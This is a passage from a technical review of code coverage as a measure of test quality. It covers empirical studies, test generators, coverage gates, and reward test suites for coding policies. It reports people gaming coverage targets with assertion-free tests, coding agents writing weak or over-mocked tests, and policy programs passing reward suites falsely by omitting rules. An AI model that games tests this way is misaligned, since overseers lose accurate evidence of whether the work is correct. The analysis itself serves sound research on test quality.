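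*Code Coverage and Post-release Defects* (Kochhar, Lo and colleagues, 2017) compared the coverage of 100 large open-source Java projects with the number of bugs reported after release. It found no significant correlation between the two, either across projects or across files. This could mean that coverage has little effect, or that the projects and files with more tests also had more faults to find.

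Gren and Antinyan (2019), in *On the Relation Between Unit Testing and Code Quality*, studied a telecommunications product with more than two million lines of code. They counted the bug fixes in each of the 680 files whose unit tests covered either all or none of the code and whose coverage stayed the same during about a year of development. Fully covered files tended to have fewer defects, but the correlation was only −0.17 for statement coverage and −0.19 for branch coverage. Gren and Antinyan squared the statement coverage correlation, concluded that coverage explained 2.9% of the variation in defects, and called the effect of unit testing on code quality questionable.

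The difference in defects between covered and uncovered files could be large even though the correlation was only −0.17. Gren and Antinyan used a *rank-biserial correlation*, which compares every covered file with every uncovered one. It is the share of pairs in which the covered file has more defects, minus the share in which the uncovered file does. Suppose that 10% of covered files and 27% of uncovered files have one defect each, and the rest have none. The covered file then has more defects in 7.3% of pairs and the uncovered file in 24.3%, so the correlation is −0.17. Uncovered files are 2.7 times as likely to have a defect in this example, but the correlation is weak because most pairs are ties. Without the average number of defects in each group, we can't tell how much difference coverage made.

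Gren and Antinyan considered confounding. They met with groups of 10 to 14 software designers and found no sign that developers chose which files to test by size, complexity or likelihood of errors. They then assumed that simple and complex files were equally common in both groups of files, and did not adjust for size or complexity. This is a weak safeguard, because full coverage is easier to reach in a short file, which also has less code that could contain defects.

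Ahmed and colleagues compared individual statements and methods in 49 open-source Java projects. They measured which statements the projects' tests covered on December 1, 2014, then counted the later bug fixes that touched each statement, covered or not, until somebody changed it for another reason. Covered statements had an average of 0.68 later bug fixes, and uncovered statements had 1.20. For methods, the figures were 0.40 and 0.87 per line.

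The correlation between coverage and later bug fixes was only −0.11 for statements. This is compatible with the near-halving of bug fixes because the number of fixes varies so much between statements. Coverage is therefore a poor predictor of whether a particular statement will need a fix, but it may still help developers choose which group of statements to test first.

For whole classes, the result was the opposite. Those with full statement coverage had 0.90 later bug fixes per line, compared with 0.24 for the rest, a result Ahmed and colleagues call strange. Developers may have written more tests for risky code, though the data do not establish this. The counts are rough, because the program that identified bug fixes found only 43% of them, and 37% of the changes it labelled as fixes were something else.

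Comparing statements removes the objection about suite size, because suite size does not explain why the statements a suite runs need fewer fixes than those it skips. But good developers may write tests for code that was already more correct. Ahmed and colleagues accept that this may be part of the explanation, but they think the main cause is that tests expose bugs and developers then fix them. Their study does not separate the two explanations.

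### Model-written and human tests for Python bugs

In June 2026, *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests*, by Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, reported a large difference in fault detection between test suites with similar coverage. The study used 29 real bugs from BugsInPy, a collection of faults in open-source Python projects. Tests written by Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 20 of the bugs (69%), and human-written tests detected five (17%). Average line coverage was 88.5% for the model's tests and 84.8% for the human ones, average branch coverage was 82.1% and 75.2%, and neither coverage difference was statistically significant. Vathana and colleagues present this as direct evidence that coverage is an insufficient proxy for fault detection.

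The model was asked to write a test for the affected function and could use a description of the bug and the code change that fixed it. The human tests came from the projects' repositories, and developers had written them before the fault was known or without regard to it. Developers usually fix the bugs that such tests detect before those bugs enter a project's history, so historical bugs are mostly ones that the existing tests missed. Vathana and colleagues also selected only bugs for which the repository had at least one failing test. A human suite that included those failing tests would have detected all 29 bugs, so the comparison apparently left them out.

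Vathana and colleagues acknowledge the difference in information and limit their conclusion about models to tests written when a bug is fixed. Their conclusion about coverage needs a similar limit. The coverage figures are averages over 52 tasks, 23 of which did not involve the historical bugs, so they do not show that coverage was similar for the 29 bugs. Even if it was, the result would show only that someone who knows about a fault can write a test for it that runs little additional code, not how well coverage predicts detection when nobody knows where the fault is.

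In one of their examples, a function in the video downloader youtube-dl converts subtitle times such as "3.5" into seconds. The human-written test tried several valid times and two invalid ones. The model added ".5s", which the function failed to parse. Since the existing test already covered both accepted and rejected inputs, the new input probably exercised little or no additional code.

In another small comparison, cited by Al-Ahmad and colleagues, Díaz-Arrieta and colleagues found that manual tests for seven blocks of code detected significantly more faults than GPT-4o's tests, although both had coverage above 80%. In both studies, suites with similar average coverage differed substantially in the faults they detected, but neither study supports a general ranking of human and model-written tests.

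## What coverage-maximizing test generators find

Developers who write tests by hand usually have aims besides coverage. An automatic test generator can add tests solely to increase coverage, stopping when it runs out of time or uncovered code. The faults those tests miss indicate fairly directly how useful high coverage is without a person's judgment behind it.

### Searching for uncovered branches

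EvoSuite, a research tool for Java, generates tests by optimization. It starts with a *population* of random test suites and scores each one with a *fitness function*, which by default measures how close the suite comes to covering every branch. It is more likely to build the next generation from suites with better scores. *Crossover* swaps tests between two suites. *Mutation* here means changing the tests rather than the program, by adding a call or altering a value. The cycle repeats until the time limit.

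The fitness function has to measure how close a test suite comes to covering each missed branch. Suppose a delivery function contains `if total >= 990`. Orders of 200 and 900 both take the false branch, so they give the same branch coverage, but 900 is only 90 short of the true branch, while 200 is 790 short. EvoSuite scales each distance *d* to *d*/(*d* + 1), so that no single branch dominates the total, and adds up the results. The suite with the order of 900 scores better, and small changes can then bring the order up to 990. If the condition is a true-or-false flag, however, every input that misses the branch is equally far from it, and the search is little better than random guessing.

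Randoop uses *feedback-directed random generation*. It picks a method at random, takes the arguments from call sequences it has already built, and runs the new sequence. If the sequence runs normally, Randoop can reuse it in longer ones. If it breaks a general rule, such as that an object must equal itself, Randoop reports a failing test. Randoop uses the results of these runs, rather than code coverage, to guide generation.

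### Assertions recorded from the program

Neither tool knows what the program is supposed to do. Once the search ends, EvoSuite removes tests that add no coverage, runs the rest and writes assertions that match the results. Randoop also records what it observes. For the first delivery function, which wrongly charges 5 on an order of exactly 50, a generated test might be:

```python
def test_fee():
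    assert delivery_fee(50) == 5
```

If a programmer later changes the standard fee to 6 by accident, this test fails. Recorded assertions are therefore well suited to *regression testing*, which checks that a change has not broken existing behavior. As with snapshot testing, though, the test passes despite the existing fault. It fails when somebody repairs the function, and the programmer then has to work out whether the repair or the test is wrong. These tools can expose an existing fault only if it causes a crash or breaks a general rule.

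### Generated tests and the Defects4J faults

Shamshiri, Just and colleagues (2015), in *Do Automatically Generated Unit Tests Find Real Faults?*, tried EvoSuite, Randoop and the commercial tool AgitarOne on the 357 faults in Defects4J. They generated tests from the fixed version of each program and ran them on the faulty version. This simulates a developer introducing the fault into correct code that already has generated tests.

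The researchers gave EvoSuite three minutes per class and Randoop three minutes per run. Both tools make random choices, so the researchers ran each ten times per fault. They ran AgitarOne once because it needed manual work.

| Tool | Faults found by at least one suite | By more than half of the suites | By all ten suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSuite | 145 | 83 | 38 |
| AgitarOne | 130 | – | – |
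| Randoop | 93 | 54 | 28 |

Together the tools found 199 of the 357 faults, or 55.7%. A fault counted as found if any of up to 21 test suites detected it, but only 19.9% of the individual suites detected their fault. A developer who ran EvoSuite once would have found about 82 faults on average, or 23%.

Suites that detected their fault had significantly higher coverage than those that did not, and the correlation between coverage and detection averaged 0.40 per tool. Shamshiri and colleagues also checked how much of the code changed by the repair was run by each unsuccessful suite. The table shows their EvoSuite results, with projects ordered by coverage.

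| Project | Statement coverage | Faults found per run | Misses that ran none of the changed code | Some of it | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | 35% | 9% | 50% | 31% | 19% |
| Commons Lang | 55% | 14% | 42% | 24% | 34% |
| JFreeChart | 68% | 37% | 36% | 19% | 45% |
| Commons Math | 78% | 40% | 23% | 27% | 49% |
| Joda Time | 87% | 31% | 6% | 27% | 67% |

In projects with low coverage, EvoSuite usually missed a fault because its tests didn't run all the relevant code. In projects with higher coverage, a larger share of the missed faults were in code that the tests ran in full. EvoSuite achieved its highest coverage on Joda Time but found a smaller share of the faults there than in JFreeChart or Commons Math. Shamshiri and colleagues suspect that EvoSuite deleted useful assertions from the Joda Time tests while removing unstable ones. Joda Time handles dates, so an assertion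 may depend on the current time and fail on a later run.

No tool ran any of the changed code for 12 of the faults, most in the Closure compiler. One of these faults can be reached only by a test that builds a graph of a program with nested loops and error handlers. The developers did this by giving the compiler a short piece of JavaScript, which a generator is very unlikely to compose by chance. Other faults were in private methods, which a test can normally reach only through other methods, or in code that runs only when several true-or-false flags have the right values.

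Five faults went undetected even though the tests always ran all the changed code. One was an integer overflow, which occurs only with large numbers. In another, the programmer had forgotten to declare that Java could save a class's objects to a file. Any test that creates such an object covers the code, but only a test that tries to save one can detect the omission. The other three faults affected complicated internal objects that a simple assertion on a returned value could not check. On average, a tool found 49% of the faults that the developers' tests revealed through an exception, but only 37% of those that needed an assertion.

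Pursuing coverage also produced misleading failures. AgitarOne reached hard-to-cover code partly by calling private methods directly and replacing other parts of the program with stand-ins. On average, 46% of its failing tests failed for reasons unrelated to the fault.

These results may overstate the tools' ability to find faults, because the fixed version can contain clues. One fault was in a function that recognized hexadecimal numbers beginning with "0x" but not "0X". The repair added "0X" to the code, and EvoSuite takes candidate strings from constants in the code it tests. It found the fault with the input "-0XeD", which it would probably have had more trouble generating from the faulty version. Gay's *Detecting Real Faults in the Gson Library Through Search-Based Unit Test Generation* reports that EvoSuite's tests detected seven of another 16 real faults, from Gson, a Java library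 for handling JSON data.

### Coverage-directed tests of critical systems

A generator that aims for coverage should at least do better than the same amount of random testing. *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (Gay, Staats and colleagues, 2015) checked this on seven control systems: four from the avionics company Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking with the space station, and two parts of an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to a patient.

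They generated the tests with a *model checker*, a program that either proves a claim about a system or finds a counterexample. For each coverage goal, they gave it the claim that no run could meet that goal, so any counterexample was a test that met it. They removed redundant tests and compared each suite with random tests that had the same total number of steps, where each step gives the system one set of inputs. Matching the number of steps avoids counting a long test the same as a short one.

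The table shows the median share of mutants detected when the oracle checked only the system's outputs. *Observable MC/DC* is a stricter form of MC/DC that also requires a condition's effect to reach an output. Its suites differed in size from the others, so they are compared with separate random suites.

| System | MC/DC suites | Random, same length | Observable MC/DC suites | Random, same length |
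|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit display 1 | 19% | 36% | 91% | 84% |
| Cockpit display 2 | 80% | 86% | 96% | 89% |
| Vertical flight guidance | 59% | 78% | 98% | 77% |
| Lateral flight guidance | 80% | 93% | 95% | 90% |
| Shuttle docking | 23% | 2% | 27% | 2% |
| Infusion manager | 32% | 11% | 43% | 12% |
| Infusion alarms | 41% | 15% | 58% | 15% |

On all four avionics systems, the MC/DC suites did worse than random tests. The suites for the first cockpit display achieved 100% MC/DC but detected only 19% of the mutants. When the oracle also checked every internal variable, the same suites detected 89%. Most of the mutants had therefore caused errors in the program's internal state that did not reach an output.

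Gay and colleagues attribute this partly to how the model checker builds tests. Its tests are short, often only one or two steps, and leave most inputs at false or 0. Suppose the shop's website computes:

```python
free = member and (large or coupon)
show_badge = free and logged_in
```

A generator can isolate each condition on the first line while leaving `logged_in` false. If `show_badge` is the only output, it stays false in all those tests, and they miss any fault on the first line because the later condition *masks* the earlier one. Random tests vary all the inputs and run for up to ten steps, so an error has more chances to reach an output. Observable MC/DC rules out this kind of masking by definition, and its suites beat random tests on every system in the table. But full coverage is harder to achieve under this criterion, and the docking suites reached only 51%.

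Random testing did badly on the other three systems because much of their behavior starts only after a particular series of inputs. On the shuttle docking system, 1,000 random tests met less than half of the MC/DC goals. A model checker can work out the required series of inputs, and on these three systems that ability mattered more than masking.

Gay and colleagues also tried using coverage only to select tests, by drawing random tests and keeping those that covered something new. On the avionics systems, these suites usually detected more mutants than random suites of the same length, by up to 13%. As in the selection experiment by Chen and colleagues, coverage was useful for choosing among tests made another way, and the poor results came from building tests that did just enough to meet each goal.

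The infusion pump systems also had ten known real faults. To test for these, the researchers generated the coverage-directed tests from the faulty versions, as a developer would have to. With an oracle that checked only outputs, 1.8% of the MC/DC tests for the infusion manager failed, compared with 27.3% of the random tests. This reverses the result for mutants. Many of the real faults were omissions, such as failing to handle simultaneous requests to start and cancel an infusion, and coverage criteria don't require tests for missing code.

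The real-fault comparison is limited because Gay and colleagues could not tell which fault had caused each failure, so they counted failing tests instead of detected faults. Random tests were longer, which gave each one more chances to fail. A single fault can also account for most of the failures. The alarm system, for example, ignored any alarm condition present at startup, and almost every random test triggered this fault.

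### Whether the fuzzer with the most coverage finds the most bugs

A *fuzzer* runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and looks mainly for crashes. Many fuzzers use coverage as a guide, keeping any input that reaches new code and trying variations on it. Crashes can be detected without assertions, so coverage might predict success at finding bugs better in fuzzing than in unit testing.

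In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours. They found a very strong correlation between the coverage a fuzzer achieved and the number of bugs it found. But the ranking of fuzzers by coverage did not strongly agree with the ranking by bugs found.

These invented results for two fuzzers show how both can be true:

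| Hours | Coverage, fuzzer X | Bugs, fuzzer X | Coverage, fuzzer Y | Bugs, fuzzer Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2 | 42% | 1 |
| 8 | 55% | 5 | 58% | 4 |
| 23 | 60% | 6 | 64% | 5 |

Across the six pairs of figures, the correlation between coverage and bugs is high (0.90) because both rise with time. Yet X always finds more bugs than Y, despite having less coverage. Böhme and colleagues therefore recommend measuring agreement between rankings instead of correlation. They also found that results after one hour did not strongly agree with those after 23 hours, so a short trial is a poor way to choose a fuzzer for a long run.

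Some of the disagreement may be noise in the bug counts, since bugs are rare and luck affects which fuzzer finds them. On FuzzBench, Google's platform for comparing fuzzers, a coverage ranking agrees with a bug ranking more closely than a second, independent bug ranking does. Coverage may therefore be a reasonable substitute for a small bug count, although neither is very reliable for ranking similar fuzzers.

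### Language models as test generators

Developers now combine coverage tools with language models. CoverUp uses coverage to guide a model's test writing. Meta's TestGen-LLM keeps a model-written test only if it builds, passes reliably and increases coverage (Sion and April, 2026, *Who Verifies the Builder?*). This filter makes sense for regression testing, but it discards any test that fails because the existing code is wrong.

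Models can also copy a fault into a test, as Zhao and colleagues found when they gave models buggy code. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-Based Test Generation* that hiding the code may not help if the model works from a description that another model wrote from the faulty code.

Sion and April measured the benefit of having a separate model write the tests, using three small services with 46 planted faults. Tests written by a model in a fresh context detected more of the faults than tests written by the model that had built the service, though they occasionally expected a wrong result. Using a model from a different company did not improve detection. The original programs were correct, so the builder's tests missed the planted faults because they left behavior unchecked, not because they copied a bug.

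### Coverage of the task description

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) proposes *prompt coverage*, which measures how much of the task description the tests cover, instead of how much of the code. Its coverage goals are the requirements in the description, so it can reveal an untested requirement even when the program has no code for it.

A simple parser first splits the description into requirements, roughly one per sentence. A language model then reads the description and a test, and the tool records the probability *p* that the model judges the test to follow from the description. The model's *surprise* is −log *p*, which is low when *p* is high. Next, the tool makes the model pay more attention to one requirement and measures the surprise again. The requirement counts as covered if

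surprise with extra attention − original surprise < τ,

where τ is a threshold of zero or below. Prompt coverage is the share of requirements that at least one test covers.

The tool adds attention by changing the weights that control how much each word influences the model. If a requirement receives less than 10% of the total weight, the tool increases its share. At 4%, for example, it multiplies the requirement's weights by 2.5, which brings the share to about 9% after rescaling. Suppose the requirement is free delivery on orders of 990 or more, and the test expects a fee of 0 on an order of 995. If the extra attention raises *p* from 0.60 to 0.70, surprise falls from 0.51 to 0.36. This change of −0.15 is below the threshold of −0.05, so the test covers the requirement.

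To see whether the measure helps, Tambon and colleagues collected faulty model-written programs for 88 tasks from HumanEval+ and 68 from LiveCodeBench, two Python benchmarks. A random selection of the benchmark's tests had missed each fault. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, then wrote more tests. It received the faulty program with the uncovered lines marked for code coverage, and the task description with the uncovered requirements marked for prompt coverage.

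| Benchmark | Guided by | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Code coverage | 61% | 18% |
| HumanEval+ | Prompt coverage | 92% | 49% |
| LiveCodeBench | Code coverage | 51% | 24% |
| LiveCodeBench | Prompt coverage | 76% | 57% |

Prompt coverage found about two and a half times as many faults as code coverage. Across the two benchmarks, code coverage still found nine faults that prompt coverage missed.

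The experiment does not show how much of this gain comes from the new measure. The model saw the faulty program when guided by code coverage and the description when guided by prompt coverage, and a model given faulty code tends to write tests that accept its wrong results. On HumanEval+, the code-coverage tests detected 30% of the faults they triggered, compared with 53% for prompt coverage. If the code-coverage tests had also detected 53% of the faults they triggered, their overall detection rate would have risen from 18% to about 33%, closing nearly half of the gap. A fairer test would give the model the plain description, with no requirements marked, and measure how many faults its tests detect.

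The choice of faults also put code coverage at a disadvantage. Coverage on such short programs quickly approaches 100%, so few uncovered lines may have been left to mark. In one example, a function should return −1 when its first number is larger than its second, but the program has no code for this case. A single ordinary test runs every statement, which leaves no uncovered lines to guide further testing.

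A separate analysis gives some support to prompt coverage as a measure. Among suites with three tests, an increase in prompt coverage from zero to 100% was associated with an increase of 7 to 39 percentage points in the probability of detection, depending on the benchmark and on which of two models computed the coverage. The association was weaker in larger suites.

Prompt coverage requires access to a model's internal weights, which rules out most commercial models. Extra attention can also change the surprise for reasons unrelated to the test, so Tambon and colleagues adjusted the threshold on a few examples to reduce this noise. They tried the measure only on short Python tasks, and it was less closely related to code coverage on LiveCodeBench, where the requirements are often embedded in a story.

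Under prompt coverage, as under statement coverage, one suitable test is enough to meet a goal. A test suite can therefore cover a rule that gives free delivery on orders of 990 or more without testing an order of exactly 990.

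## Coverage targets in software organizations

Test generators are programmed to increase coverage, and developers have a similar incentive when their employer sets a minimum, such as 80%. Some teams enforce the minimum with a *coverage gate*, an automatic check that blocks any change that falls short. An ordinary gate accepts any passing test that runs the code. Aviation guidance also sets a coverage figure, but developers must first write their tests from the requirements.

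### Raising the figure without testing better

The easiest way to satisfy a gate is to leave out the assertions. Here is a test of the delivery function that lets customers collect their orders for free:

```python
def test_delivery_fee():
    for total in (20, 80):
        for pickup in (True, False):
            delivery_fee(total, pickup)
```

The four calls run every line, branch and path, so line coverage is 100%. But the test fails only if the function crashes, so it would still pass if the shop charged 500 for delivery.

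A weak assertion has nearly the same effect and is harder for a reviewer to notice. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) give the example of a method that creates a buffer, copies data into it and returns it. Their example test, which checks only that the result is not null, covers the whole method but would still pass if somebody deleted the line that copies the data.

Developers can also concentrate on code that is easy to cover. *How coverage can be used (and abused) to guide testing* (Aniche, 2022) lists the common complaint that coverage forces people to test getters, which are methods that only return a stored value. Suppose tests cover 700 of a program's 1,000 lines, and 100 of the uncovered lines are in getters. Testing the getters raises coverage from 70% to 80% but leaves the other 200 lines untested. Excluding an untested 125-line file from the count instead also gives 80%,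 because 700 of the remaining 875 lines are covered. Exclusions can be legitimate, such as when code can never run, so a reviewer has to look at what the team excluded.

A single test can cover a lot of code and check little of it. In *The Problem With Code Coverage Metrics*, Umer (2016) recalls a team that had frequent bugs despite 76% coverage. One small test alone accounted for 40% coverage. It called a high-level method with valid inputs but never with missing or wrong ones.

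A target can discourage developers from improving the code. Suppose tests cover 80 of 100 lines, and a developer replaces 20 covered lines of repetitive code with five covered lines that do the same job. Coverage falls to 65 of 85 lines, or 76%, so an 80% gate blocks a change that added no untested code. The ploeh blog's *Code coverage is a useless target measure* (2015) describes developers in a hurry who left code as it was because improving it would have lowered their coverage.

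### Marick's argument

The testing consultant Brian Marick made the best-known case against coverage targets in *How to Misuse Code Coverage*, a late-1990s paper. He did not object to measuring coverage. Batchelder's *Flaws in coverage measurement* quotes him as writing that coverage tools help only when people use them "to enhance thought, not replace it."

Marick treats an uncovered line as a clue that the tester overlooked something, and the tester should find out what. Suppose the delivery function has a line that rejects negative totals, and the coverage report shows that no test runs it. A test with a total of −1 would cover the line. But the tester may have missed it because they never thought about invalid orders, in which case they should also try a missing total or a total entered as text. These tests may reveal that the function doesn't check for such inputs. The coverage report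 could not show this because a missing check has no code to mark as uncovered.

If the tester adds only the −1 test, coverage reaches 100% and the report no longer shows any sign of the problem, even though the other invalid inputs are still untested. *Test Coverage* (Fowler, 2012) quotes Marick's more general point that a suite with a weakness coverage can detect probably also has weaknesses it can't.

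In *Classic Testing Mistakes*, Marick (1997) describes a dialog box whose error checks no test has run. He advises the tester to think of all the mistakes a user could make there, instead of working out how to trigger the checks on three particular lines. Marick reports spending a little under 5% of testing time reading coverage results, rethinking the tests and writing new ones.

Marick expected testers whose managers judge them by coverage to reach the target as fast as they can, by spending less time on test design and by not testing code that is already covered. According to a passage that Umer quotes, when Marick visited organizations that required about 85% coverage before shipping, a few people usually had substantially more, but everyone else was close to 85%. Marick suspected that the people near 85% had added tests until they met the requirement and then stopped.

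The clustering suggests that the gate influenced when people stopped adding tests. It doesn't show that their tests were poor, and some people might have stopped at 60% without the gate. Looking for uncovered code can also lead to good tests when people have time to think. In the 1994 experiment by Hutchins and colleagues, tests that people added for rarely executed code often detected faults much better than their initial tests, although the testers had seen some of the faulty versions.

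### How Google uses coverage

Google computed coverage for a billion lines of code every day but set no minimum for the whole company, as Ivanković, Petrović and colleagues describe in *Code Coverage at Google* (2019). Teams could set their own goals, and many joined a voluntary system with five levels. At level 1 a project did not use automatic coverage measurement, and at level 2 it did. The higher levels had thresholds for line coverage:

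| Level | Project coverage | Coverage of each change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | at least 60% | at least 70% |
| 4 | at least 75% | at least 80% |
| 5 | at least 90% | at least 90% |

On Google's testing blog, Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020) call project coverage of 60% "acceptable", 75% "commendable" and 90% "exemplary". They advise against broad top-down mandates because the right level depends on how important the code is, how often it changes and how long it will last. For individual changes, they consider 90% a good lower threshold and 99% a reasonable goal.

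Project coverage is a poor way to monitor individual changes. If tests cover 40,000 of a project's 100,000 lines and a developer adds 100 untested lines, project coverage falls only from 40.00% to 39.96%. Coverage of the added lines is 0%, which makes the lack of tests obvious. A threshold for changed lines also lets a team with old, poorly tested code improve gradually, without first writing tests for all of it.

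Google's code review tool displays these figures and colors line numbers green for covered lines and orange for uncovered ones. A reviewer can then ask for a test of a particular line or decide that it doesn't need one. Arguelles and colleagues consider such discussions more valuable than an arbitrary target, since a line that only writes a debugging message may not deserve a test. The percentage does not reflect this judgment because, as *Productive Coverage* (Ivanković, Petrović and colleagues, 2024) points out, the usual measures treat every statement or branch as equally important.

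On an average day in 2018, only 0.5% of developers ran the coverage command by hand, whereas 33.5% ran tests from the command line. Most developers therefore saw coverage in the review tool.

In 2019 Ivanković and colleagues surveyed 3,000 randomly chosen contributors to Google's code, and 512 replied. When writing a change, 45% found coverage useful often or very often, and another 25% sometimes did. For reviewing a change, the figures were 40% and 28%. Of the 286 people who added a comment, 60% were generally positive about coverage and 16% were negative.

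These results describe opinions, and only 17% of those invited responded, so people who cared about coverage may be overrepresented. Ivanković and colleagues list as open questions whether the display led developers to write more tests and whether it sped up reviews. Median project coverage rose gradually from mid-2016, and they suspect that the voluntary levels contributed. But more projects also began measuring coverage during those years, so the rise could partly reflect which projects were in the data.

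### The case for a minimum

A coverage target is easy to check because most languages have tools that can measure coverage on every change with little human work. Mutation testing gives more information about whether tests check results, but it has to run the tests against many altered copies of the program.

Low coverage is much easier to interpret than high coverage, so a minimum target can help identify teams that have left large parts of a program untested. The comparison of Java projects by Gopinath and colleagues supports this use because coverage distinguished poorly tested projects from well-tested ones far better than it ranked the well-tested ones.

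Arguelles and colleagues recommend that teams block deployments that miss their agreed coverage target, but warn that developers may treat the target as a formality. They think raising coverage from 30% to 70% matters much more than raising it from 90% to 95%. They give no data for this, and in several experiments with small programs, fault detection rose most steeply near full coverage. They may still be right if the last few percent take far more work to reach.

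Their argument about habits also depends on experience. They report that teams that prioritize coverage start designing code that is easier to test, with smaller parts and clearer interfaces, and that this reduces defects in the long run. They also call it an open research question whether coverage alone reduces defects. Ivanković and colleagues cite an IBM survey in which test suites improved after teams started measuring coverage, which is different from enforcing a minimum.

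Other practitioners favor changing developers' habits more directly. Shore's *Don't Measure Unit Test Code Coverage* recommends investigating why defects escaped testing and changing the team's process to prevent similar ones. Umer taught the team with 76% coverage to write better tests without ever mentioning coverage, and reports that the number of bugs fell significantly.

Critics of coverage targets may still expect high coverage. Fowler expects thoughtful testers to reach the upper 80s or 90s, but is suspicious of 100%. *100% coverage is not that trivial* (2025), a later post on the ploeh blog, complains that people had taken the claim that coverage is useless as a target to mean that it is useless altogether.

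### Evidence that people game targets

Much of the evidence for gaming comes from personal accounts. The most direct is in The Coder Cafe's *Code Coverage*, whose author worked on a team with an 80% target. The author admits that the team often wrote tests just to meet the target, and that they themselves sometimes stopped testing once the code had met it. The accounts from Marick, Umer and the ploeh blog are observations of other people. These accounts show that gaming happens, but not how often, and none compares similar teams with and without a target.

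Fujita and colleagues examined popular JavaScript projects that use snapshot tests and found a median statement coverage of 86.7% but a median mutation score of only 36.5%. The two medians come from slightly different sets of projects because some projects failed to run under one tool or the other. The mutation score also counts mutants that no test could detect. Even so, a gap this large suggests that many tests run code without checking it closely. It does not show that coverage targets caused the problem, since developers can forget assertions without any pressure to raise coverage.

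Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded from their correlations that coverage should not be a quality target. Their experiment used random subsets of existing tests, so it provides no evidence about how developers respond to such a target.

To measure gaming of a coverage gate, a researcher could look for an unusual number of changes with coverage just above the threshold, then compare their tests with those written before the team introduced the gate. If coverage rose but the mutation score of the covered code fell, the gate probably encouraged weaker tests. A drop in the number of assertions per test would be further evidence of this.

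### What coding agents test

Coding agents, language models that edit code and run commands, often write tests without any coverage requirement. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined agents' pull requests, or proposed changes to a project. About half of those that changed tested code included no changes to tests. When agents changed both code and tests, the tests increased coverage of the changed lines in only 35.9% of cases in Java and 22.5% in Python.

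The study goes too far in describing the rest as failures by agents to test their own changes. Existing tests already covered 61.5% of the changed lines in Java, and a new test of a covered line can't raise that line's coverage, even if it adds an important input or assertion. This explanation is weaker for Python, where existing tests covered only 27.0% of the changed lines.

In pull requests that included tests, *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found no sign that agents left their changes less covered than people did. Agents' tests did cover less of the code they exercised than people's tests did, but only in pull requests that changed nothing but tests.

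Coding agents usually seem to work toward a passing test suite. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) describes in detail one run in which an agent ran its 93 tests four times, with 16, 3, 1 and 0 failures. The agent never measured coverage, although coverage tools were installed.

*Beyond Test Presence* (2026) found that agents wrote weak assertions more often than people did, though the gap was less clear than the researchers had expected. It classed an assertion as weak if it checked only that something existed, had a certain type or met a true-or-false condition. About 15% of the agents' assertions were weak. Another 12% did not match any pattern the researchers recognized, compared with 1.5% of people's. That category includes Python's plain `assert` statement, which can check an exact value, so these assertions were not necessarily poor.

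Agents also use *mocks* more often. These are stand-ins for parts of a program, such as a fake payment service. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests* (2026), 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. Mocks are often useful, but a test can cover the code around a mock while checking only the reply that the test itself told the mock to give.

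These results don't show how agents would respond to a coverage gate, but Meta's TestGen-LLM applies one to tests written by a model. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) summarizes an evaluation on Instagram in which 75% of the tests built correctly, 57% passed reliably and 25% increased coverage. A test without assertions could satisfy all three requirements, so the percentages don't measure how many of the accepted tests checked anything useful.

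In the experiment by Tambon and colleagues, a small model asked to cover marked lines often wrote tests that triggered faults without detecting them, although this may be largely because it had seen the faulty code.

*LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, generates extra tests with instructions meant to prevent such problems. The model writing the tests must target uncovered lines of a reference solution but assert an outcome that the task description requires. Each test must fail before the feature exists, pass on the reference solution and cover something new, and the model may not weaken a test to meet a coverage target. Requiring a test to fail first does not guarantee a useful assertion, however. A test that only calls a new function fails with an error before the function exists, then passes and covers new lines whatever the function returns.

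## Coverage of the reference solution and the behavior of the policy's programs

Builders usually measure a reward suite's coverage on the reference solution, but the suite is used to reward *submissions*, the programs that the policy writes, which have different branches. Even if the tests take every branch of the reference (full branch coverage), they may miss a branch that exists only in a submission.

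A submission's branches can divide the inputs into different classes than the reference's branches do. If one of the submission's classes lies entirely inside a larger class of the reference, the suite may contain no input from the smaller class.

The reference solution and the policy's program may have very little in common. In *ProgramBench*, by Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), a model receives a working program and its documentation, but no source code, and has to rebuild the program in any language. An agent wrote the tests by repeatedly measuring line coverage of the original program and adding tests for uncovered lines. On a sample of 100 tasks, average line coverage was 79.7%. But the models used the original's language in only half of their 1,800 attempts. Among the solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median length was 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals.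 A list of uncovered lines in a C program does not show which lines of a Python rewrite the tests will miss.

High coverage also did not guarantee that a test would reject a wrong program. Yang and colleagues ran the tests on a dummy program that did nothing useful. When the agent wrote tests without a check on assertion quality, the dummy passed 18.5% of them. With the check, it passed 3.7%, and the researchers deleted those tests too.

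### Three false passes on one task

A short task from the HumanEval benchmark, which Tambon and colleagues use as an example, shows how reference coverage and submission coverage can differ. The function `rounded_avg` receives two positive integers, *n* and *m*. It must average all the integers from *n* to *m*, round the result and return it in binary. If *n* is greater than *m*, it must return −1. Here is a reference solution:

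```python
def rounded_avg(n, m):
    if n > m:
        return -1
    total = 0
    for i in range(n, m + 1):
        total += i
    return bin(round(total / (m - n + 1)))
```

The example uses three of the benchmark's tests for this task. The inputs 1 and 5 should give `'0b11'` (binary for 3), 7 and 13 should give `'0b1010'` (binary for 10), and 7 and 5 should give −1.

**A missing rule.** Suppose the suite has only the first two of these tests, and the policy leaves out the `if` and its `return -1`. The program passes, and the tests run all four of its statements, so its statement coverage is 100%. The coverage tool can't mark the omitted lines as uncovered because they aren't in the program. On the reference, however, the same tests run five of the six statements, or 83%, and the uncovered one is `return -1`. A builder who saw this would add the test with 7 and 5. The submission returns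 `'0b0'` for that test, so it would fail.

The reference raises this alarm only because it handles the rule in a separate statement. The whole function could also be one line:

```python
    return -1 if n > m else bin(round((n + m) / 2))
```

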